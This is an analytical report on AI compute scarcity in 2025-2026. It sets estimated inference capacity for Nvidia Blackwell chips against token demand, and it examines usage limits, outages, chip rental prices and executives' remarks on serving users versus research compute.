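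Companies' own staff are also heavy users. Google's internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day in May, though that is still only about 3% of Google's total.

### Why more tokens need not mean more compute

The number of chips needed to process a given number of tokens depends heavily on the size of the models, so a company that processes ten times as many tokens may not need ten times as many chips. Google's token total includes the short AI summaries in its search engine, and the company doesn't disclose which models generate them. Pichai said that engineering and hardware improvements had brought the cost of answers in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, to its lowest level since launch.

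The kind of token also matters, because a model can process many input tokens at once. Prices give a rough idea of how much compute per token varies. In Zhu and colleagues' price list, a million cached input tokens cost $0.10 with Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5, while a million output tokens from its larger Opus models cost $25, 250 times as much. The 55 billion tokens in their logs would have cost about $40,400, an average of $0.73 per million. As agents spread, cheap cached input makes up a larger share of tokens, so token counts grow faster than the compute used to process them.

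Revenue also appears to have grown more slowly than token counts. Understanding AI, citing Exponential View, puts the industry's annualised AI revenue at $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times the figure a year earlier. Exponential View's estimate of all tokens was growing about tenfold a year in the spring. The periods differ, but the two figures suggest that average revenue per token was falling by more than half each year. Cheaper models, more caching and price cuts could all have contributed.

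### How many tokens the chips could produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how many output tokens per second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could supply if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these Blackwell-generation chips by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Epoch AI chose it because its design is public and it was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5 and well behind GPT-5.5.

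The calculation covers requests with 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens, each with 1,000 output tokens, on racks of 72 linked chips. It divides the work into prefill, when the model reads the input and fills the KV cache, and decode, when it writes the output. For each stage, Epoch AI calculated the time needed to do the arithmetic and the time needed to move the data between memory and processor, and assumed that the stage takes as long as the slower of the two.

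Prefill for a request with 8,000 input tokens takes a GB200 rack about one millisecond at full arithmetic capacity. If B users send such requests at once, prefill takes about B milliseconds. Moving the data takes much less time, so arithmetic limits prefill speed.

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode. The model's parameters take up about 500 gigabytes in a compressed format, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them takes about 0.87 milliseconds per token, or about 870 milliseconds for all 1,000 tokens. Each fetch lets the rack write the next token for every user in the batch, so the fetch time is the same for one user as for hundreds. Over the 1,000 tokens, each additional user adds only about half a millisecond for fetching that user's KV cache and about as much for arithmetic.

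The rack can do the arithmetic for the next batch's input while it is waiting for data from memory, a technique called chunked prefill. The time to complete a batch is then approximately

t = max(1.5·B, 869 + 0.5·B) milliseconds.

The first term is the arithmetic for both stages, and the second is the data movement. The table applies this formula to different batch sizes.

| Users at once (B) | Time per batch | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
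|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 940 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 330 |

Up to 869 users, each additional user makes better use of the parameters the rack has to fetch anyway. Beyond that point the processors are fully occupied, and more users only slow the service for everyone. Longer inputs lower this limit, to about 130 users with 25,000 input tokens, because the work of relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the input's length. A provider can also speed up decode by using a small model to predict the next few tokens and the large model to check them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when memory is the limit. With all of this included, the theoretical capacity for short requests came to 36 billion output tokens per second.

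Real systems are slower than Epoch AI's formulas predict. Epoch AI compared the formulas with 111 test runs from SemiAnalysis's public collection, which used an earlier Kimi model that appears to have the same core design. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and each step took an extra five milliseconds. These adjustments lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack handling short requests from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

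The correction is uncertain. Without it, the formulas overestimated the test results by a factor of five on average, though by less for the fastest systems. The tests used much smaller systems than a full 72-chip rack, so the final figures extrapolate beyond the data. The figures are also calculated as if every chip sold were installed and working.

Across all the Blackwell chips counted, the corrected capacity was 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests, 6 billion for medium ones and 0.5 billion for the longest. A 16-fold increase in input length thus reduces output by a factor of 40.

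The figure for long requests is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as a single exchange whose input the model has to read from scratch. Extending its formulas to 128,000 tokens suggests that reading the input would take most of the chips' time. An agent with 95% of its history in the cache would skip most of that work, so the same chips could serve several times as many tokens.

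### Setting capacity against demand

Epoch AI's estimate of demand, 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens per second, is an extrapolation from two companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. With 25 input tokens for each output token, that is about a million output tokens per employee per day. Some engineers at Apple are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 5 million output tokens at the price of Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million at the price of Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which implies about 14 million daily users. If each of them used as much as a Meta employee, they would need about 0.2 billion output tokens per second. If each spent $300 a day at Kimi K2.6's price, they would need 4 billion.

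The upper figure must be more than people are willing to pay for today. Fourteen million engineers spending $300 a day would spend about $1.5 trillion a year, more than four times the revenue of the whole AI industry in October 2026. Apple's $300 is also a ceiling, and most engineers may stay well below it. The 43 developers in Zhu and colleagues' logs received an average of 4.3 million output tokens each over several months of collection. At Opus prices, Apple's limit would buy more than that in a day. Those developers were mostly working on university research and some may have joined late, so heavy commercial users could easily need far more. Still, a difference this large makes the top of the range doubtful.

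Epoch AI concluded that the Blackwell chips it modeled would struggle to meet this potential demand at the longest input length, but it compared demand based on 25,000-token requests with capacity for 128,000-token requests. If each request has 128,000 input tokens, Meta's monthly total contains fewer output tokens, and the worldwide estimate based on it falls to about 0.03 billion output tokens per second. Apple's limit gives about 0.24 billion at Opus prices and with the 80% caching that Epoch AI assumed. Both estimates are below the capacity of 0.5 billion. Demand would probably exceed capacity only at Kimi's lower prices, where $300 buys about five times as many tokens.

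Exponential View's estimate of 5 billion tokens per second for all providers is a better measure of current use. The table splits this total into input and output tokens in the same proportions as the three kinds of request, and compares the result with Epoch AI's capacity estimates. Epoch AI assumed that every chip it counted was used for serving, but companies also need chips for training, so the third column reserves half for development, about the share Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

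| Input tokens per request | Capacity, all counted chips serving | Capacity, half reserved for development | Current use, if all requests had this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 10 billion | 0.56 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3 billion | 0.20 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 0.25 billion | 0.04 billion |

All figures are output tokens per second. Reserving half the chips cuts capacity for medium-length requests from 6 billion to 3 billion, which is below Epoch AI's high demand estimate of 4 billion. For the longest requests, even the low estimate of 0.2 billion would use most of the remaining capacity. In every row, capacity is at least six times current use, even with half the chips reserved.

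Such a large margin is hard to reconcile with Pichai's complaint about supply, or with the usage limits and rising chip rents that other companies reported in 2026. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price as gross margin while Moonshot charges close to its costs, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run. Providers also need capacity for peaks, which reached 1.7 times the average load in the Microsoft traffic that Gao and colleagues used.

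For long requests, these adjustments remove the surplus. Dividing 0.25 billion by 1.7 for peaks and by 3.75 for a model that needs more compute leaves about 0.04 billion, which happens to match current use. Counting caching and the 60% of the world's computing power that Epoch AI left out would raise the capacity estimate, while excluding chips that do other work, such as ranking advertisements, would lower it. On this data, the world could already be short of compute for long agent sessions, or it could still have several times what it needs. For short requests, there is plenty of capacity under any of these assumptions.

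A worldwide total is also a poor measure of whether an individual company has enough chips. Spare chips at Meta, for example, would help Anthropic's customers only if Anthropic could rent them. A developer may therefore have to choose between serving its users and training its next model even when the industry as a whole has spare chips.

### What different growth rates would mean for training

Epoch AI puts more weight on growth than on current levels. It estimates that capacity for a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year. The arithmetic speed of the world's chips grows at that same rate, and their memory speed grows 4.1-fold. Epoch AI also estimates that demand grows about tenfold a year, based on Google's total and Exponential View's estimate. Google's own figure for growth in the year to May 2026 is sevenfold, and its API traffic grew about 4.5-fold in the year to October.

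If demand grows tenfold a year, the size of today's surplus has little effect on when a shortage begins. The ratio of demand to capacity rises 2.9-fold a year, so reserving half of the chips for development brings the shortage forward by only about eight months. If demand grows 4.5-fold a year, the ratio rises 1.3-fold a year, and the same reservation brings the shortage forward by two and a half years.

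A comparison with Epoch AI's capacity estimate requires a measure of demand for a model of fixed size at a fixed price, and none of these growth rates provides one. Smaller models keep catching up with older, larger ones, and prices have fallen. GPT-4o, for example, cost four to six times less than GPT-4 had at launch. Lower prices attract new uses, so some of the tenfold growth may have happened only because tokens became cheaper to produce.

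Suppose a developer starts with 100 units of compute, half for serving and half for development, and its fleet grows at Epoch AI's rate, to 340 units a year later. The invented cases below vary the growth in tokens and the compute each token takes.

| Growth in tokens | Compute per token | Needed for serving | Left for development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | unchanged | 500 | none (160 short) |
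| Tenfold | halved | 250 | 90 |
| Sevenfold | unchanged | 350 | none (10 short) |
| Sevenfold | halved | 175 | 165 |
| 4.5-fold | unchanged | 225 | 115 |

If tokens grow sevenfold or tenfold with no gain in efficiency, the developer could not serve everyone even if it stopped training. It would have to raise prices or turn users away. Epoch AI expects that in such a shortage, prices for the largest models would rise and everyday users would move to smaller ones. In the other three cases, development gets more compute than the 50 units it started with. Its share of the fleet stays almost the same if tokens grow sevenfold and compute per token halves. The share falls to about a third with 4.5-fold growth and no efficiency gain, and to about a quarter with tenfold growth and half the compute per token.

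## Observed rationing: usage limits, outages and chip prices

From early 2025 on, AI companies that could not serve every request mostly capped how much each customer could use instead of raising prices.

### Limits in 2025

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, and soon had more traffic than it could handle. In early February it stopped API customers from adding money to their accounts because of "server resource constraints", according to Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025). Customers could still spend their existing balances. DeepSeek also raised the price of its chat model to $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, and a company representative warned afterwards that capacity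 would stay tight during the day, The Japan Times (2025) reported. Since DeepSeek moved some machines to research at night, it probably ran out of chips only in its busiest hours.

OpenAI ran short of GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes, twice within a month. When it released GPT-4.5 on February 27, only subscribers paying $200 a month could use it. Chief executive Sam Altman explained that OpenAI had been growing a lot and was "out of GPUs". He promised tens of thousands more the following week, when subscribers paying $20 would also get the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025). On March 27, after a new image generator became popular, he wrote that "our GPUs are melting" and announced temporary limits. Free users, who were still waiting for the feature, would soon get three images a day, TechRadar's *‘Our GPUs are melting’* (2025)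 reported. Nolan's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs* (2025) noted that Altman did not specify the limit for anyone else. Both shortages followed a launch, and Altman expected both to be brief. They are evidence that OpenAI had little spare capacity for a sudden surge in demand, but weak evidence of how it divided its chips over the year.

In April 2025, an Amazon spokeswoman denied that limits on the company's cloud platform Bedrock reflected a shortage, saying they gave tens of thousands of customers "fair access". The news site The Information had reported that some customers using Anthropic's models through Bedrock had received increasingly frequent error messages for a year and a half. It cited four customers and two consulting firms, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Says AI Rate Limits Are For ‘Fair Access,’ Not Capacity Constraints*. The Information's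 report suggested that Amazon lacked servers or was holding some back for large customers, though it also quoted a large customer that had met no constraints.

The two explanations overlap. A company with plenty of servers has little reason to ration access, except to stop one customer's sudden burst of requests from slowing everyone else's. Errors concentrated in busy hours would point to a shortage, while errors at all hours would point to a fixed allowance per customer. Neither PYMNTS nor The Information is known to have printed such figures from either side. Amazon was also Anthropic's main training partner by then, so it had to supply chips for both training and inference. But the complaints concerned only Bedrock, so they are weak evidence about Anthropic's training.

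Anthropic tightened its own limits that summer in response to agents. Claude subscribers already had an allowance that reset every five hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) reported that from August 28, Anthropic would add a weekly limit covering all models and a separate one for its Opus 4 model. Anthropic estimated that subscribers could still use Sonnet 4, a cheaper model, for 40 to 80 hours a week, and expected the limits to apply to less than 5% of subscribers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that some people were running Claude Code around the clock and that one had used "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". Anthropic also told subscribers, in an email posted in tankenmate's *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs* (2025), that heavy use, account sharing and resale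 were affecting capacity for everyone.

Anthropic therefore had two reasons to set weekly limits. Even a company with idle chips would want to cap a customer whose usage was worth a hundred times the subscription fee.

### Metering and outages in spring 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic began setting different usage limits for busy and quiet hours. From March 13 to 28, it doubled the five-hour allowance except from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, which is morning in America and afternoon in Europe, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Before the offer ended, it also made the allowance run out faster during those busy hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that an employee announced this change on X after days of complaints and estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. The change affected subscribers on the cheaper Pro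 plan most, while only around 2% of those on the largest plan would notice a real difference.

Weekly allowances did not change, so Anthropic was apparently trying to move usage to quieter hours more than to reduce it. The busy period made up 30 of the week's 168 hours. If the chips had been fully used during the other 138, doubling the allowance in those hours would have made the shortage worse. Serving chips may have been idle then, or Anthropic may have been using them for work it could postpone, such as rollouts.

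Claude also suffered frequent outages from mid-February. Its API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8, according to the Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. That amounts to almost 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% availability that software companies typically promise. According to an Economist article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, Claude was down for around 30 minutes a day in April. That is about twice the 90-day average. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, told the Journal that he preferred Anthropic's model but had switched his company's agent to OpenAI because Claude kept going down.

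Outages are weaker evidence of a chip shortage than usage limits are, because faulty software can also cause them. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. Growth that fast can cause some failures that more chips would not fix.

The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* lists several changes that sellers of coding agents made to their plans in the same months. In March, the coding tool Windsurf replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas and sold extra usage at API prices. In early April, OpenAI began charging businesses for Codex by the token instead of by the message. It also introduced a $100 plan for long coding sessions and adjusted its cheaper Plus plan to favour many short sessions. Shortly before, OpenAI had announced that it would close its video app Sora, partly to free up compute.

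GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, limited use of its coding assistant Copilot on April 10, citing rapid growth and intensive use. On April 20 it stopped accepting new subscribers to its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans, but its free plan stayed open, according to GitHub (2026). The company tightened usage limits again, removed Anthropic's Opus models from the Pro plan and offered refunds to customers who wanted to leave.

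GitHub explained its limits more clearly than most companies did. Its session limits protected the service from overload at peak times. Its weekly limits controlled the cost of long tasks in which several agents worked in parallel, and GitHub wrote that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than the monthly fee. A shortage of chips therefore explains the session limits better than the weekly ones. GitHub also left the free plan open while closing the paid ones, which suggests that it was more worried about heavy use under a flat fee than about the number of users.

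### Why companies used quotas before raising prices

Companies usually respond to a shortage by raising prices, but the Journal described that as perilous for AI companies competing fiercely for users. A customer who leaves because of a price rise may not come back when chips are plentiful again. Unlike a price rise, a quota does not affect light users.

Flat subscriptions give companies another reason to prefer quotas. In an invented example, a company has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Ninety-five of them cost it $5 each, and the other five run agents all day and cost it $500 each. The company takes in $2,000 and spends $2,975. If it raises the fee to $30 and everyone stays, it roughly breaks even. But if 45 light users leave, it takes in $1,650 and spends $2,750, a bigger loss than before. Capping each heavy user at $200 of compute would cut its costs to $1,475 without affecting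 the other 95 subscribers. Usage was similarly concentrated in the real cases, since Anthropic expected its weekly limits to apply to fewer than one subscriber in 20.

Companies can also vary quotas by the hour, as Anthropic did, which they can't do with a monthly fee. They can announce quotas as temporary and relax them when new chips arrive. DeepSeek limited usage and raised prices at the same time in February 2025, but the price rise applied to API customers, who already pay per token.

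A smaller allowance for the same fee is a price rise for anyone who uses all of it. As agents spread, companies also began openly charging heavy users by the token. When GitHub gradually reopened Copilot subscriptions in June, it encouraged customers who had used up their allowance to move to a larger plan or pay for extra usage (*Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening*, 2026). GitHub did not say whether it had obtained more computing capacity. Even if it had not, charging for extra usage would have removed much of its reason to keep new customers out.

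### How the limits changed from May to November 2026

On May 6, Anthropic doubled the five-hour allowance for Claude Code on paid plans, ended the faster depletion during busy hours for Pro and Max subscribers, and raised API limits for its Opus models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the changes to new chips from its agreement with SpaceX to use Colossus 1 and from other recent deals. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reported that Amodei said the purpose of the SpaceX agreement was to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers.

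A week later, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly allowance by 50%. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) describes the increase as temporary and gives July 19 as its extended end date. Anthropic kept extending the offer, and by September it had lasted almost four months and gone through four end dates, according to paddo's *The Raise That Is a Cut* (2026).

On August 29, Anthropic announced that it would permanently raise the standard weekly allowance by 25% from September 14. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported this as an increase, while Reece (2026) called it "actually bad news". If the standard allowance before May was 100 units, subscribers had 150 during the offer and 125 after it, a drop of 17%, as Anthropic pointed out. Subscribers who used their whole allowance therefore paid 20% more per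 token than in August.

Anthropic did not mention a shortage in that announcement. The raised allowance was in effect for most of the third quarter, when the company also used $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute. That expense would have given it good reason to trim the allowance even if it could still get the chips.

Complaints continued into the autumn. The Vietnamese news report *Anthropic tặng lượt reset hạn mức Claude cho thuê bao trả phí* says that on November 11, Anthropic gave paying subscribers a single reset of their five-hour and weekly limits, to use by December 10, because technical faults had used up allowances faster than intended. One customer on a Team plan had reached the weekly limit about 30 hours after it last reset. Some of these users hit limits because of accounting faults, so their complaints are poor evidence of a chip shortage. The reset could also let many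 subscribers use far more than usual in one week, which suggests that Anthropic probably had some spare capacity.

### The price of renting chips

Usage limits reflect each company's pricing as well as its supply of chips. Rental prices measure scarcity more directly, and they rose for most of the year. In late 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one, according to the Journal. The Economist reported that by May 2026, renting an H100 cost around 30% more than in November.

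Most of the market had expected H100 prices to fall considerably as the newer Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By spring, customers had instead booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

The reported rise in Blackwell chip rents depends heavily on the starting date. Using data from Ornn, a firm that tracks chip rents, the Journal reported a 48% increase in two months. Tunguz, also citing Ornn, reported a 114% increase in six weeks, starting from a low in early March and ending later in the spring. For August, Akash Network (2026) gives medians that the research firm AIMultiple compiled from the posted prices of 69 providers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures for October.

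| Date in 2026 | Chip | Price per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Blackwell | $2.75 | Ornn index |
| Early March | B200 (Blackwell) | $2.31 | Ornn index |
| Early April | Blackwell | $4.08 | Ornn index |
| About mid-April | B200 (Blackwell) | $4.95 | Ornn index |
| August | B200 (Blackwell) | $6.22 | median posted price |
| August | H200 | $4.47 | median posted price |
| August | H100 | $3.38 | median posted price |
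| October 16 | H100 | $2.74 | completed rentals |
| October 12–18 | H100 | $3.53 | median advertised price |

Posted prices are often higher than what customers pay, so the August figures do not prove that Blackwell rents kept rising after April. Other evidence suggests they stayed high. In June, the chief executive of Baseten, a company that serves AI models for other businesses, said its cloud suppliers would charge about 94% more for B200s when contracts came up for renewal in October, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026). Late in October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported Ornn data showing that rents had risen since January by 120% for the B200, 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. Prices for completed H100 rentals rose 4.6% in the 30 days to October 16,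 despite a small dip in the last week.

Prices were rising in China too. On October 12, a buyer in Beijing offered 88,000 yuan a month for an H100 server, slightly more than the highest price in other regions, according to SMM's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. If the server holds the usual eight chips, the offer comes to about 15 yuan per chip-hour.

Supply could not increase quickly. Baseten's chief executive said an order for 1,000 GPUs took 12 to 15 months to arrive. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, was already making its most advanced products at full capacity, and a new factory takes two to three years to build. The Economist found that five large cloud companies had tripled their combined capital spending since 2024, while about 50 of the largest hardware suppliers had increased theirs by only half.

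Since January, the H200's rent had nearly doubled relative to the H100's. The two chips have the same rated arithmetic speed, but the H200 has more and faster memory, which helps most with generating text. The relative increase suggests that much of the additional demand came from inference, although some could have come from developers training reasoning models, because rollouts also need fast memory.

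Higher rents also raise the cost of training. A run that uses 10,000 B200s for 90 days takes 21.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $50 million at the early March price and $107 million six weeks later. Large developers mostly rely on long contracts, so they pay something like the new price only for extra chips, whether those chips serve users or train models.

### What rationing implies about training

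Usage limits are good evidence that companies had too few chips for serving, at least at busy times and at the prices they charged. To see what follows for training, let Q be the compute that would satisfy every user. With a fleet of C units and D of them in development, the unmet demand is

U = Q − (C − D).

For a given fleet and a given demand, users face tighter limits when the developer keeps more compute for training. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of compute and their users want 70. The first keeps 60 for development and leaves 30 units of demand unmet. The second keeps 40 and leaves 10 unmet. An observer who used usage limits to measure the damage to training would conclude that the first developer's training was harmed more, even though it has 50% more compute for development. Anthropic, which sets a minimum amount of compute for model development, may resemble the first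 developer.

Limits can also tighten because Q has grown, even if D has not changed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's development compute more than doubled in 2025, the same year that Altman limited image generation and delayed GPT-4.5 for most subscribers. GitHub rationed Copilot even though the product relies largely on models that other companies train.

Anthropic's decision in May to use new chips for its subscribers is harder to interpret because it is consistent with two explanations. Anthropic may have protected its research while customers went short, then given customers the new chips first. Or it may have already taken chips from research, and given the new ones to customers because Colossus 1, which mixes chip generations, could not be used for a large training run. If Colossus 1 took over serving from other data centres, some of the chips there could have gone back to research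 without any public sign.

DeepSeek comes closest to a visible case of users taking chips from researchers. DeepSeek says all its machines were serving customers during the day, which left none for researchers, yet its daytime shortage continued.

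## What developers say about the trade-off

Executives sometimes talk about how their companies divide chips internally, which usage limits don't show. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving users had left less compute for research. Most other executives said that customers or another product didn't get enough compute, or only that compute was scarce.

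| Speaker | Period described | What went short |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Late 2024 and January 2025 | Service to Claude users |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | March 2025 | Research |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2025 | New API customers, and the release of better models |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | January 2026 | Next-generation research |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | February 2026 | Not specified |
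| OpenAI's statement on Sora | March 2026 | A video product |
| Sarah Friar, OpenAI | Spring 2026 | Projects she did not name |
| Boris Cherny, Anthropic | Spring 2026 | Not specified |

### OpenAI's researchers in March 2025

Around the end of 2025, OpenAI posted a video on X in which Brockman looked back at the launch of its image generator in March. He said OpenAI did not have enough compute to keep up with demand, so it decided to "take a bunch of compute from research and move it to our deployment". He called this "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. During the same surge in demand, Altman wrote that OpenAI's GPUs were melting, and OpenAI limited users' image generation.

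If Brockman's account is accurate, it is a case of absolute crowding out, at least briefly. He did not say how many chips OpenAI moved or when the researchers got them back. The effect over the year may have been small. For example, moving a fifth of OpenAI's research compute for two months would have cut research's supply for the year by about 3%. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's development compute more than doubled in 2025. A brief loss could do more damage if it interrupted a large training run, but Brockman spoke only of research in general, and OpenAI could have freed the chips by postponing experiments.

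The video was also an argument for spending more on data centres. OpenAI followed it with a diagram called "OpenAI's Compute Flywheel", in which more compute leads to better products and better products lead to more revenue. Gizmodo suspected that OpenAI was making an excuse, because Altman had recently declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, and many people thought OpenAI had fallen behind. The shortage in March was visible at the time, but only Brockman's statement supports the claim that OpenAI took chips from research. His account is plausible because demand rose within days, leaving little time to obtain new chips.

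The diagram and the story about March are consistent if researchers lost compute first and the customers OpenAI kept helped pay for more chips later. Brockman did not compare the two effects.

In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a Big Technology interview from the spring of 2026, Brockman said that deciding how to allocate compute within OpenAI was becoming more painful. He was explaining why the company had chosen to concentrate on text models instead of video. That was a choice between two lines of research, which OpenAI could have faced even if it had no customers. Researchers can nearly always find a use for more chips, so a dispute among them is weak evidence that serving users is taking compute from training.

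### Alibaba and other Chinese developers

At a summit in Beijing on January 10, 2026, the moderator asked Lin, often called Justin Lin in English-language reports, how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within three to five years. Lin put the chance at 20% and called that optimistic. He said that American compute might be ten to a hundred times "ours" and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. At Alibaba, by contrast, "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

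A second translation, in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, uses "most of our compute" instead of "the vast majority". eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports the same contrast with American research. The substance of Lin's claim is therefore well documented, but the exact share is not.

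"Delivery" may cover more than serving. Lin's team provides models to the customers of Alibaba's cloud business. In the same discussion, he said that phone manufacturers had asked for a model with three to four billion parameters because the existing ones were too large or too small, and the team made one. He also said that a little reinforcement learning could now fix problems that business clients used to struggle with. If Lin counted such work as delivery, part of the compute he was complaining about went to training models for customers rather than to research on the next generation of models.

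Lin described how Alibaba divided its compute at only one moment, so a high share for serving users doesn't by itself show that growing demand caused the shortage of research compute. Qwen's researchers had too little compute even in 2023, before reasoning models and agents raised demand. Lin said they tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because they didn't have enough compute to run every experiment on one with 7 billion. He also said that the enormous token use American companies saw in coding had not yet appeared in China.

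An invented example shows how much of the gap in research compute could come from the smaller Chinese fleet. Suppose an American developer has 100 units of compute and uses half for development, while a Chinese developer has 10 units and uses 80% to serve customers. The American company then has 50 units for development and the Chinese company has 2, a 25-fold gap. The smaller fleet accounts for a factor of 10 and the smaller development share for a factor of 2.5. Even if the Chinese company stopped serving customers, it would have only 10 units for development, a fifth as many as the American company. At the upper end of Lin's range, where the Chinese fleet is a hundred times smaller, fleet size would account for even more of the gap.

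A company in Lin's position may nevertheless lose more development compute to each additional customer than an American company does. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) connects his remarks with American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. When a developer can't use customers' payments to buy more chips, almost all of the compute for new customers has to come from development. How closely this describes Alibaba depends on what chips it can still obtain. The high bid for an H100 server in Beijing in October 2026 suggests that some advanced chips were available in China at high prices.

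Lin had reasons to emphasise the shortage. It explained why Qwen trailed the American developers, and his team stood to gain if Alibaba gave it more chips. The moderator ended the discussion with an appeal for more investment and compute for young researchers. On the other hand, Lin admitted that a speaker at such an event was not supposed to be negative about everything, and he was in a good position to know his own team's resources.

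Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, seemed to support Lin at the same event, but translations of his remarks differ. In Geopolitechs' version, Tang repeats Lin's point that delivery ties up compute. In ChinaTalk's, he says that Lin himself is still tied up with delivery work and that talented people need more time for innovation. In both versions, Tang was talking about Lin's situation, not Zhipu's compute.

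Tang gave a different reason for restraint when he discussed training in general. He said aggressive reinforcement learning still improved models, but not by much, and that a company might spend one or two billion on scaling and get very little in return. A developer that believed this would train less even if it had no customers to serve. Zhipu had also just gone public in Hong Kong, so Tang, its founder, had reason to tell investors it would spend carefully.

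Three other Chinese developers, Tencent, Moonshot and DeepSeek, are not known to have made a claim as direct or as strong as Lin's. Yao Shunyu, a principal AI researcher at Tencent who was formerly at OpenAI, said compute might eventually become the bottleneck. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, focused on efficiency, including a training method that he said doubled how much a model learned from each token. ChinaTalk's summary of his talk does not mention competition for compute between customers and training. DeepSeek did not attend, and its clearest statement on the trade-off remains its account of moving machines to research at night in early 2025.

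### The closure of Sora

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, the video generation app it had launched the previous September. The company wanted to focus its staff and computers on fewer projects, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). It would also not offer video generation in ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that the website and app would close on April 26 and the API in September.

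A week earlier, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) attributes this to the broadcaster CNBC. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in public, saying it had to make trade-offs on products that used a lot of compute, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*.

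*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that before OpenAI announced it was closing Sora, it had already moved Sora's processing resources to running Spud, the code name of a new model for coding and business products. The chips went from serving video users to serving coding customers. Both are uses of finished models, so the compute for training may not have changed. OpenAI did not say that it closed Sora to get more chips for training.

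OpenAI kept the Sora research team but narrowed its task. In its statement, also quoted in TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*, OpenAI said the team would continue its research on world simulation, meaning models that predict how physical scenes change, to advance robotics. The team had also proposed training a new model, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Without a video product, OpenAI had less reason to train a successor to Sora's model. It may therefore have given up some future training as well, but because it preferred text models, not necessarily because it needed the chips to serve customers.

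Sora was also losing about $1 million a day, and its daily users had fallen from a peak of about a million to less than half that. Copyright holders objected to its use of their work. *Slopped Out*, by Tangermann, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI closed Sora because it wanted the compute for coding and business products, not because of the costs or legal risk. The closure also disrupted a planned $1 billion deal with Disney.

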